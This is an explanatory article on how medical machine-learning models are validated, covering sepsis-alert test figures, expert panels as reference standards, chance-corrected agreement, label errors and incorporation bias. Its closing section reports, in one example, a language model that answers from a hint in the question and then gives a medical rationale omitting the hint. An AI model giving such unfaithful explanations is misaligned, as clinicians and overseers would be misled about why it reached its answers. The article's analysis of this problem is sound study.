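# Expert Review of Model Outputs as Validation in Medical Machine Learning

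## What it means to validate a medical model by expert review

Expert review in medical machine learning is a structured assessment by clinicians of a model's outputs, the reasons it displays, or the patterns it has learned from data. Developers use this assessment as evidence about the model, which may be a risk score, an image classifier, a system that recommends treatments, or a language model that drafts clinical text. Expert review usually accompanies a second kind of evidence, held-out accuracy, which measures how well a model predicts the recorded answers for cases excluded from its training.

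Developers call both of these validation, which can cause confusion. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes the term as "ill defined" and adds that people may wrongly take "validated" as a sign that a model is approved for use on patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) titled their article *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

### A sepsis alert and its test

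Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The hospital's data team collects 5,000 past stays, each with the patient's readings (heart rate, temperature, blood tests) and a label, sepsis or no sepsis, assigned afterwards by applying a fixed rule to the chart. The team sets 1,000 stays aside and runs a learning algorithm on the other 4,000 to find combinations of readings that tend to precede a sepsis label. The result is a formula that turns a patient's current readings into a risk score. The team picks a threshold above which the score triggers an alert, then runs the alert on the 1,000 stays it set aside.

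| | Sepsis recorded | No sepsis recorded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom no alert fires, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. This last measure affects the nurses most, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is. In a hospital where only 10 stays in 1,000 involve sepsis, an alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 7.5%.

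All these figures change when the team changes the threshold. Researchers therefore also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses at random would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

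Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model assigned a 10% risk of sepsis to 200 held-out patients and about 20 of them had it, the model is well calibrated at that level; if 40 did, it understates the risk by half. A model can rank patients very well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every risk would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The test on the 1,000 stays is an internal validation, because those stays come from the same hospital and years as the training data. An external validation uses patients from somewhere else, though the exact boundary is debatable. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of seven models for a complication of kidney dialysis, reports that 14% had any external validation under its own definition and 43% under a looser one.

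Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, sells a sepsis alert whose first version performed much worse in outside studies than Epic had reported. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, covering more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The second version has performed better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported internally.

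The other measures were less reassuring. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though every site had tuned the model on its own past patients. A patient scoring 25 would therefore trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The 60% also excludes some patients with sepsis, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases from the test.

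### What the score is a score of

A good held-out score shows only that the model reproduces the recorded answers in data like its own. The Epic figures illustrate the restriction to similar data. Clinician review usually concerns the other limit, the reliance on recorded answers.

Hospitals have several official ways to decide from a chart whether a patient had sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts with its scores hidden from staff. They then evaluated the same scores against three definitions, so the differences in results came from the definitions and not the model. The definition most common in research identified 5,832 cases and gave an AUROC of 0.89. The one behind US hospital quality reporting identified 2,366 cases and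 gave an AUROC of 0.94, and the one designed for public health surveillance identified 3,881 cases and gave an AUROC of 0.85.

The human-made answers used to score a model can also be wrong. Boman (2023), in *Human-Curated Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Data*, described a model that outlines the adrenal glands, two small organs above the kidneys, on CT scans. Its median overlap with radiologists' outlines was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, but on several scans the overlap was zero. A radiologist who had not drawn the original outlines reviewed those scans and found that in some of them the model had outlined the correct gland, but a bug in the labelling software had swapped left and right in the recorded answer. Boman concluded that the score measures how well an algorithm emulates the human-made answers, not how well it does its job. The case is a clear example of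 what expert review can add to a held-out score, since it took a person looking at individual scans to find the error.

### Four things a clinician might be vouching for

Now the hospital asks three physicians to judge whether some of the sepsis alerts are "appropriate". That word could mean at least four things: that the output is correct, that it agrees with what clinicians would have said, that the displayed reasons make medical sense, or that acting on the alert would be acceptable. Four invented patients show how an alert can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

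The first patient is a woman two days after a hip operation, whose alert lists slightly faster breathing and a falling platelet count. The physicians, who see only what her chart held at that moment, would not have expected sepsis, but they find the reasons sensible and don't object to an extra blood test. By the next morning she has a bloodstream infection and her kidneys are failing. The second patient has a fever, a racing heart and a high white-cell count. The physicians all agree that he has sepsis and would start antibiotics, but he has an inflamed pancreas and no infection. The third patient has sepsis, and the physicians recognise it, but the reason displayed is that somebody ordered his blood test at three in the morning. The fourth patient is dying of cancer and has asked for comfort care only. She has sepsis and the displayed reasons are sound, but the intensive treatment that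 the alert is meant to prompt would go against her wishes.

| Patient | Output correct | Clinicians agree | Reasons plausible | Acting acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After hip operation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Inflamed pancreas | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Blood test at 3 a.m. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Comfort care only | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the four claims fails for one patient while the other three hold, so no claim follows from the other three. A form with a single box marked "appropriate" does not record which claim failed. The physicians would probably tick the box for the pancreas patient and hesitate over the hip patient, but a developer who wants to know whether the outputs are correct would need the opposite answers.

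Each claim also needs its own evidence. Correctness needs a reference standard, the best available method of deciding the true answer for a case, and in medicine that method is often itself a panel of clinicians. Agreement needs reviewers to write down their own answers to compare with the model's. Plausibility is how well a stated reason fits what clinicians already believe, and a plausible reason may not be the one the model used. Acceptability concerns what a clinician would be prepared to do, and trials are needed to show whether patients then fare better.

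Timing also affects acceptability, because a correct alert is useless if staff have already noticed the problem. Dutta and colleagues tested this by counting only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUROC did not change when they used the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cutoff. It fell to 0.75 when they used the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they are worried about a patient's circulation. Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. A physician who reviews old charts and is asked only whether the alert was correct would miss whether it came early enough to be useful.

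### Face validity and its neighbours

Simulation modellers call expert review face validity, which Sargent (2005), in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, defined as asking people who know a system whether the model or its behaviour is reasonable. Sargent listed it among many validation techniques. Another, historical data validation, is a held-out test, in which modellers build the model on part of the data and test it on the rest.

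Health economists also use the term "validation". Their models follow an imaginary population through years of illness and treatment and add up the costs and healthy years, so that a health service can decide whether something like a screening programme is worth its price. *Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012) sets out good practice on behalf of ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research, and the Society for Medical Decision Making. Experts assess face validity by examining a model's structure, data sources, assumptions and results. Verification means checking that the code does what the modellers intended. Modellers test cross validity by comparing the model with others of the same problem, and external validity by comparing its results with what happened to real patients. Predictive validity is a stricter test, in which they make the forecast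 before the events happen and then compare the two. Eddy and colleagues rated external and predictive validity as the strongest forms.

For the sepsis alert, verification would catch an error such as entering Fahrenheit temperatures into a formula that expects Celsius. Testing the alert at another hospital would help assess external validity. Running it silently on next month's patients, as Dutta and colleagues did with the Epic model, tests predictive validity. A physician who scrolls through fifty alerts and finds them sensible provides face validity, which supports two of the four claims: plausibility and, loosely, agreement.

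Validation terms vary in meaning between sources. Eddy and colleagues treat "internal validity" as another name for verification, while Sargent uses it to mean how much a simulation with random elements varies between runs. People who build clinical prediction models use "internal validation" to mean testing on held-out data. ISPOR's *Model Validation II Task Force*, which is to update the 2012 recommendations, gives the lack of consensus on terminology as one reason it was formed.

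According to *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015), experts who assess a simulation's face validity usually examine a flowchart or a set of equations. They can do so because a simulation is what Sargent calls a structural model, one whose logic and causal relationships people wrote down. He contrasts structural models with empirical models, which are built purely from data. A machine-learned sepsis alert is an empirical model. The second Epic model, for example, is an ensemble of decision trees that an algorithm fitted to patient records, and it has no diagram of how sepsis develops for a physician to inspect. The reviewer can examine only the model's behaviour on particular cases and any reasons it displays. Developers who apply the term "face validity" to machine learning therefore get the weaker part of the original procedure.

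Two of Sargent's other points apply fully to medical models. The first is that a model is valid only for a particular purpose. In the Massachusetts figures, the same model predicted sepsis within eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so approval from emergency physicians is weak evidence of how well it works in intensive care. The second is that a model that is not accurate enough under one set of conditions is invalid there, while success under many sets does not guarantee success everywhere. In expert review, a developer can therefore learn more from a confirmed failure in one kind of patient than from a long run of approvals.

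Sargent also distinguishes validity from credibility, which is the confidence users need before they will rely on a model. Clinicians' approval helps with credibility, and a hospital may reasonably want that, but the approval is evidence about the users.

### "Validated by experts" in practice

Published papers often use these terms for very thin procedures. In *Discrete Event Simulation Model for Cost-Effectiveness Evaluation of Screening for Asymptomatic Patients*, Kamenský, Rogalewicz and colleagues (2022) simulated 8,843 people with narrowed leg arteries and no symptoms, and concluded that screening would be cost-effective in the Czech Republic. They report that they verified face validity through "a consultation with a clinician" with expert knowledge of cardiology. In the next sentence they mention showing the structure and assumptions to "clinicians", without saying how many. They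 do not report what they asked the clinician, what objections came up, or what answer would have counted as a failure. They also consulted experts in health technology assessment, had a co-author who had not written the code review it, and compared the model's structure with that of other models. But the validation section describes no comparison with what happened to real patients, so the checks that Eddy and colleagues rated strongest are missing.

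The second case, which concerns medical AI directly, is Ebad (2026), who proposed a formula in *Q_AI/ML-SaMD_* that scores the quality of medical AI software out of 100. Ebad sent the factors, the reasoning behind their weights and the calculation method to six experts. Five agreed with the metric's structure and utility. The paper reports this as 83.3% agreement and takes it to suggest "strong face validity", while acknowledging the small sample. Even if the six were a random draw from all suitable experts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true level of support would run from about 36% to over 99%. The experts' listed specialties were computing, engineering and health informatics. None was clinical, although regulatory approval, liability and human factors make up much of the health half of the score. The experts were also judging a formula on paper, so their agreement is no evidence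 that software with a higher score serves patients better.

Sargent had objected to this kind of composite score two decades earlier. Someone has to choose the weights and the pass mark by judgement, yet the resulting number tends to look objective. A model can also pass with a defect that needs fixing. The most useful response came from the sixth expert, the only one to dissent. The complaint was partly about how to interpret the weights, and it led Ebad to add an explanation of them and a worked case.

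It is hard to say how often developers involve clinicians across medicine as a whole, but counts exist for some fields. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, collected 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children. Of these, 76 reported internal validation, 21 reported external validation, and 12 had a prospective part, meaning that they followed at least some patients forward in time. Only ten, about one in eight, compared the model's outputs with clinicians or other experts, although specialist knowledge is scarce in this field and clinicians' opinions would seem especially worth having. Even these ten may not all have involved expert review, because researchers can compare a model with doctors by giving both the same cases and counting who got more right, without anyone reviewing the model's outputs.

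Official guidance does little to encourage expert review. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 published frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising clinical decision tools. Nine make no recommendation about involving clinicians. Most of the others treat clinicians as users of the tool and cover training, usability or how advice is displayed. Two suggest that clinical experts check a model's predictions and explanations for errors before live use. Among the formal reporting guidelines, the checklists that journals expect authors to follow, four include items about clinicians as users and none treats them as experts. The guidance therefore gives developers who report that experts validated a model little prompting to state how many experts took part, what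 they specialised in, which cases they reviewed and which of the four claims is meant.

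## Clinicians as the source of the correct answer

Clinicians often supply the recorded answers that developers use to train and score a model, long before anyone asks them to review its outputs. Accuracy on held-out data then also depends on expert judgement.

Developers can score some models without asking for an expert's opinion. For example, hospitals record deaths within 30 days of an operation, so predictions of those deaths can be checked against the records. Some complications, such as a return to the operating theatre, are almost as clear-cut. But heart failure, dementia and the severity of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) have no single error-free test, so somebody has to weigh the evidence and decide.

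Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, describe three ways to do this. The first is a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines several tests, like those used to produce the sepsis labels. A rule is transparent and treats every patient alike, but it can include only a few tests, and the Massachusetts sepsis figures showed how much a model's score can depend on the rule. The second is latent class analysis, which treats the true diagnosis as hidden and estimates its probability from the pattern of test results. The third is a panel diagnosis, in which several clinicians review each patient's relevant information and decide together. This comes closest to what doctors do in practice.

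### How a panel reaches a diagnosis

*Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) documents every step of an expert panel at a memory clinic in Maastricht. Three clinicians, with expertise in neurology, geriatrics and psychiatry between them, judged 11 patients who might have had a disease such as Alzheimer's.

Most panels are small. Of the 63 studies in Bertens and colleagues' review that gave a number, 29 used two members and 18 used three. A two-member panel can tie, so Bertens and colleagues suggest an odd number when the panel will vote. They also advise having the same members judge every patient and reporting each member's field and years of experience, because many papers call the members "experts" without supporting the claim.

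The organisers then choose what the panel sees, usually a paper summary of history, examination and test results. Later information can help, because a disease often becomes obvious with time. The Maastricht panel first judged each patient on the findings from the first visit, then again with two years of follow-up added. *Taking a closer look*, a trial of an app in out-of-hours clinics, gave its three general practitioners the clinic's notes with diagnoses and treatments removed, plus the patients' answers to a survey two to three weeks later.

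Other researchers deliberately show clinicians less. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five emergency physicians saw only the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, without the patient's symptoms, blood results or outcome, or the AI's reading. That panel can establish what a specialist would read in the trace, but not whether the patient was having a heart attack. A model could agree with the panel on every trace and still miss heart attacks that leave no mark on it.

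Each member then usually judges the cases alone. This stops a senior or forceful colleague from swaying the others and lets researchers measure how often the members disagree. In Maastricht the clinicians filled in a web form with three questions (how impaired is the patient, what is the cause, how will the illness develop), gave their certainty for each answer as a percentage, and could not change an answer afterwards.

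Finally, the panel has to settle its disagreements. In their 2025 review, *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues sorted 318 studies by how their panels did this.

| Type of panel | What happens | Share of studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Members rate alone and a rule such as majority vote combines the ratings, or the researchers drop disputed cases | 33% |
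| Consensus | Members discuss every case together from the start | 27% |
| Staged | Members rate alone, then meet to discuss only the disputed cases | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Members rate alone, and another expert decides the disputed cases | 8% |
| Unclear | The paper does not explain the procedure | 21% |

After the three clinicians on the Maastricht panel had given their answers, two researchers picked out the cases without unanimous answers. The clinicians then discussed these cases with a facilitator, who made sure everyone spoke and pressed for arguments until they agreed. For the diagnoses that used the follow-up data, average agreement across the three questions rose from 52% to 94%. The clinicians' average confidence was 85% both before and after the meeting.

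The meeting produced agreement without making anyone more confident, and it is hard to know how much of that agreement came from better diagnosis. Some came from settling definitions, such as how much change counts as decline. Some came from the scoring, because the researchers counted a mixed Alzheimer's and vascular cause as either one to make consensus easier. One clinician also thought the members had not participated equally in the discussion, though nobody felt unable to speak.

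The Delphi technique is meant to give a group the benefit of discussion without the social pressure. Participants answer a questionnaire separately, receive a summary of the group's answers and comments, and then answer again, for a planned number of rounds. Handels and colleagues call their procedure an adjusted Delphi, with a meeting in place of the second questionnaire. Researchers more often use the full version to agree on criteria than on individual patients. Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *The LEADING guideline*, used two rounds to decide what a paper should report about its expert panel, and kept an item if its median rating was at least 6 out of 7. A Delphi consensus includes only the people who reply, and in this case 27 of the 131 people invited completed the first round and 20 the second.

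### Reporting and guidance

Readers often cannot tell which of these procedures a study followed. Bertens and colleagues found 81 diagnostic studies that had used a panel, more than a third of them in psychiatry, and 67 (83%) left out key information about how the panel worked. Only 29 explained how they handled disagreements. The studies used 17 different combinations of initial rating, decision method and way of resolving disputes. Many papers used the term "consensus diagnosis" without making clear whether the panel members had discussed anything. Reporting had not improved over time.

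That search ended in 2012. Kellerhuis and colleagues covered the following decade, in which 31% of the studies tested a software tool, including AI, and the median panel had three members. Reporting still had large gaps. Independent panels often had only two members, with no explanation of what happened when they disagreed.

Eijsbroek and colleagues' guideline is the most direct response so far. It lists 20 things to report about the data and when researchers collected them, the experts and their procedure, and the evidence that the resulting diagnosis is valid. The 30 published studies they checked against the list omitted an average of 33% of the items. Because the guideline covers reporting and does not settle how many experts to use or whether they should meet, a developer can follow it fully and still run a poor panel.

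Nobody seems to have settled those questions. *Evaluating the performance of a video expert panel in assessing respiratory rate* (December 2025) notes that there is no established guidance on the best way to form and use a panel. *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, a review published in August 2026, also calls for formal guidance. Some specific tasks do have standards. The World Health Organization, for example, has a standard method for training and calibrating people who read children's chest X-rays for pneumonia. The video study used parts of that approach for a panel that measured children's breathing rates from recordings. It compared each member's readings with the final panel reading, the member's own repeat readings and those of paediatricians. Five of the six members did well, and without these checks the sixth member's weaker performance might have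 gone unnoticed.

### Majority vote against discussion in diabetic retinopathy

The choice of procedure for setting the correct answer can change a model's measured performance. The best-known demonstration is *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), which studied Google software that grades retinopathy in photographs of the retina as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. A 2016 version of the software had used majority votes as its reference standard.

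For the new test set, three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every photograph on which their grades differed until all three agreed. The same images therefore had both a majority vote of the first grades and a final consensus grade. Of the 1,958 images, 1,813 were clear enough to grade.

If the consensus is taken as correct, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists initially identified between 74% and 82% of these, and the majority vote identified 185 (88%). The vote graded 22 of the 25 images it missed as showing no retinopathy. It also graded ten images as moderate or worse when the consensus did not.

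Such errors had fairly mundane causes. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases where their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus. In 36% of them the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. In 20% the dispute was over whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact such as dust on the lens, and in 16% over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can be the difference between a mild and a moderate grade. The retina specialists also discovered that they had been using different rules for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre and others only within one. A majority vote would have followed whichever rule more of them used.

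Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of the software against both standards. The figures are AUROCs for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Version | Against majority vote | Against consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Same model, sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The majority vote made the weaker versions look better than they were. It also understated the gain from the last set of changes, which was 0.008 under the majority vote and 0.026 under the consensus. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images appeared to add only about 1% under the majority vote, but raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984 under the consensus. This difference is plausible because a microaneurysm could occupy one pixel or less at the old resolution, so a model that could not detect it would give the same wrong answer as a grader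 who overlooked it.

The consensus can also be wrong. The specialists discussed only images on which they had disagreed, so any error that all three shared at the start went uncorrected. Their individual scores are probably inflated, since each of them helped decide the consensus they were scored against. All three reported grading more precisely in these sessions than doctors usually do in the clinic, so the consensus is a demanding standard but may be unfamiliar to the people who would use the software.

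### Agreement corrected for chance

Before relying on a panel, a developer will want to know how far its members agree. The percentage of cases on which they agree is easy to compute and can mislead, because two people who answer "safe" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither looks at the case. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest value that this difference could have had:

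kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose two physicians each label 100 model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 90.

| | Balanced set | Mostly safe set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say safe | 45 | 90 |
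| Both say unsafe | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, each physician says "safe" half the time. By chance, they would both say "safe" on 25% of cases and both say "unsafe" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the other set, each says "safe" 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, slightly above their actual agreement of 90%, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05.

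The low kappa in the second result is more than a quirk of the formula, because the two physicians flagged ten outputs between them and did not agree on any of them. If the review is meant to find unsafe outputs, their 90% agreement is no evidence that they can find them, though ten flags are too few to prove that they can't. The most informative thing to publish is the table itself, or the agreement for each answer separately. These physicians agreed with each other's "safe" ratings 95% of the time and never with each other's "unsafe" ratings.

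Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, kappas from different sets of cases are not directly comparable, and a cut-off such as "above 0.6 is good" has little meaning on its own. Kappa also has several versions. For graded scales, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-step difference counts four times as much as a one-step difference. In the retinopathy study, the weighted kappa between the specialists' majority vote and their consensus was 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, although the vote had missed 12% of the images with moderate or worse disease.

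### Why experts disagreed about myeloma records

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) used these measures to test a language model in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that doctors treat for years, and the researchers, at a university hospital in Munich, built a system that searches a patient's whole record to answer questions about it. To score the system, they needed correct answers to 500 questions about 100 patients. Two oncologists from a group of four answered each question without seeing each other's answers or the system's, and a senior haematologist settled disagreements.

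The two oncologists agreed on 326 questions. The haematologist settled another 143, and the researchers dropped the remaining 31, nearly all because both oncologists had declined to answer. Agreement fell as the questions got harder. For questions answerable from a single document, such as whether a patient was taking a particular drug, the oncologists agreed 83% of the time with a kappa of 0.69. For questions that required checking many documents against a list of criteria, such as eligibility for a particular therapy, they agreed 61% of the time with a kappa of 0.57.

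A smaller test on American hospital records shows that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most answers are the same. The oncologists agreed on 75% of the simple questions there, but 72.5% of the answers were "false" and kappa was only 0.34. On the hardest Munich questions they agreed less often, yet kappa was 0.57. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement on the simple American questions and only about 10% on the hardest Munich questions, which had many more possible answers.

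The researchers also classified the 143 disputes that the haematologist settled, which few studies do.

| Reason for the dispute | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both answers meant the same thing | 56 | 39.2% |
| One was wrong in a way that would not alter a clinical decision | 52 | 36.4% |
| Different clinical conclusions, with different consequences for treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| The question or the record was ambiguous | 10 | 7.0% |
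| One oncologist had declined to answer | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both were right at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

Most of the disagreement in the agreement figures was therefore harmless, and more than two fifths of it involved no error. This problem especially affects written answers, because two answers can be worded differently and both be right.

The classification also tests the common argument that a model is good enough if it is wrong about as often as experts disagree with each other. On the 469 remaining questions, the system met that standard, with errors on 57 (12.2%), while the oncologists had disagreed through error or conflicting conclusions on 64 (13.6%). But 33 of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' disagreements. Moll and colleagues note that this comparison may favour the system, because the researchers counted the oncologists'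 disagreements before adjudication and the system's errors after it. The same haematologist also drafted the questions, settled the disputes and judged the errors. A second oncologist reclassified 46 of the system's discrepancies without seeing the first verdicts, and the two agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67).

Some of the system's apparent errors were errors in the reference standard. The system's answers differed from the reference standard on 115 questions. In 11 the system was right and the recorded answer wrong, and in 39 both were defensible. The haematologist reviewed only these disagreements, so a wrong answer that the system and the oncologists shared would have counted as correct.

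### What wrong labels do to a score

Label errors can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a panel labels 1,000 cases "disease" or "no disease" and gets 100 of them wrong, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. A model that is right 95% of the time matches the label on 855 of the 900 correctly labelled cases and on 5 of the 100 mislabelled ones, where it makes the same mistake as the panel. Its score is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. A perfect model scores 90%, because it disagrees with the panel's 100 wrong labels.

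In general, if *a* is the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels, the expected score is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. The expected difference between any two models' scores is therefore their true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% wrong labels, a five-point advantage appears as four points. With 40% wrong, a perfect model scores 60% and a coin toss 50%. At 50%, every model scores the same. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about test sets whose human labellers are very uncertain, on which an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

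Label errors are rarely independent of the model's errors, because faint lesions and ambiguous charts are hard for both clinicians and models, and a model trained on a panel's labels can learn the panel's systematic errors. If the errors were independent, a developer who knew the label error rate could calculate the model's true accuracy. With a label error rate of 0.10 and a measured accuracy of 0.86, for example, the true accuracy would be (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95.

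| Model | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the panel's | 95% | 86% |
| Makes mistakes only where the panel made them | 95% | 95% |
| Repeats every one of the panel's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate model in the table gets a perfect score, and the model that is always correct comes third. So held-out accuracy against a panel cannot by itself show that a model is better than the panel, and a high score may partly reflect errors that the model and panel share. At least some cases need an independent check. In the electrocardiogram study, for example, a cardiologist reviewed a random sample of the traces that the panel's majority had called normal, as well as those without a majority. Ten of the 81 studies in Bertens and colleagues' review compared the panel's diagnoses with some other method,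 such as what happened to the patients later.

A yes-or-no label also hides which cases were doubtful. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells, a task on which experts often differ. Majority voting gives a borderline cell a definite label and leaves no record of the doubt. Researchers can instead ask each expert how certain they are and use the answers in the analysis, for instance by giving doubtful cases less weight. Only 5% of the studies Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed recorded certainty, and some of those used it to exclude patients with doubtful labels.

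Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against dropping disputed cases, because the remaining cases are easier and make the model look more accurate than it is. Results from *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* (Oved, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) give an idea of the size of the effect. The study tested a formula that combines three blood proteins, and three physicians reviewed each patient separately, without seeing the formula's result. The formula's accuracy was 88% on the 653 patients whom a majority had labelled bacterial or viral, and 90% on the 527 with a unanimous label. This implies an accuracy of roughly 80% on the 126 patients over whom the panel had split. Either the formula does worse on ambiguous patients or the panel mislabelled more of them, and the figures can't distinguish the two. The accuracy figures also exclude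 98 patients whose illness the panel could not attribute to a cause. Emergency doctors would see patients like these and might want the test most for them.

### When the panel has seen the result

Incorporation bias arises when the panel sees the result of the test or model under evaluation. Suppose three physicians decide which past patients had sepsis, and each chart includes the sepsis alert. If they give the alert any weight, their diagnoses will agree with it more often, and it will appear more accurate than it is. In 58 of the 318 studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed (18%), the panel had access to the result. Most of those studies compared a new test with an existing one that it might replace, and the researchers often gave no reason for showing the result.

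A reasonable argument for showing the panel the result of the test under evaluation is that a panel should have all the relevant information. If the test is informative, withholding its result will make some of the panel's diagnoses worse. Kellerhuis and colleagues consider it hard to predict whether showing or withholding the result will do more harm in a given study, and recommend withholding it as the cautious choice.

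Staged unblinding can measure how much seeing a result changes a panel's diagnoses. The panel first diagnoses every patient without the result and commits to its answers, then sees the result and diagnoses the patients again. In a hypothetical review of 200 stays, the physicians' first diagnoses match the alert in 160, or 80%. After seeing the alerts, they change 18 diagnoses towards the alert and 2 away from it, which raises the match to 176, or 88%. If they had seen the alerts from the start, the developer might have reported only the 88%. Reporting both figures shows readers that eight percentage points depend on the panel having seen the alerts. Evidence the panel did not have, such as a later blood culture, might show whether the 18 changes were corrections or deference. Only two of the 81 studies in Bertens and colleagues' review used staged unblinding.

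Hiding the result does not make the panel fully independent of the model. The Maastricht clinicians never saw the newer Alzheimer's tests, such as spinal fluid markers, because Handels and colleagues wanted diagnoses that could later serve to evaluate those tests. But the same three people made both the first-visit and final diagnoses, and when asked how far the earlier diagnosis had influenced the later one, they gave an average of 5.7 out of 10. Handels and colleagues would ideally use separate panels, which costs more. A sepsis panel that never sees the alert has a similar problem. The physicians read the same temperatures and white-cell counts that went into the model, so misleading readings may lead both to the wrong answer.

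## Judging whether a model's reasons make medical sense

A model that repeats its panel's mistakes can get a perfect score, so some developers ask clinicians to review the model's reasons as well as its answers. These reasons may be a list of the readings that most raised a risk score, an image classifier's coloured overlay on the scan, or a language model's written argument. If the clinicians find these reasons sensible, the developer counts that as evidence for the model.

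### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes two properties of an explanation. Plausibility, one of the four claims that expert review can support, is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Experiments on medical data have produced explanations with both properties, with each one alone, and with neither.

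| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | A pneumonia model raises a patient's risk because of very fast breathing, and breathing rate does enter its calculation | A language model picks an answer because of a hint in the question, then gives a medical argument that leaves out the hint |
| Implausible | A pneumonia model lowers a patient's risk because of asthma, and asthma does enter its calculation | A heat map highlights a hospital's name tag on an X-ray, although the model does not use the tag |

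A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do the most damage because it gives the reader no reason for doubt. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is unrelated to whether the output is correct. A developer who trains a model to give convincing reasons may therefore get convincing reasons for its wrong answers too.

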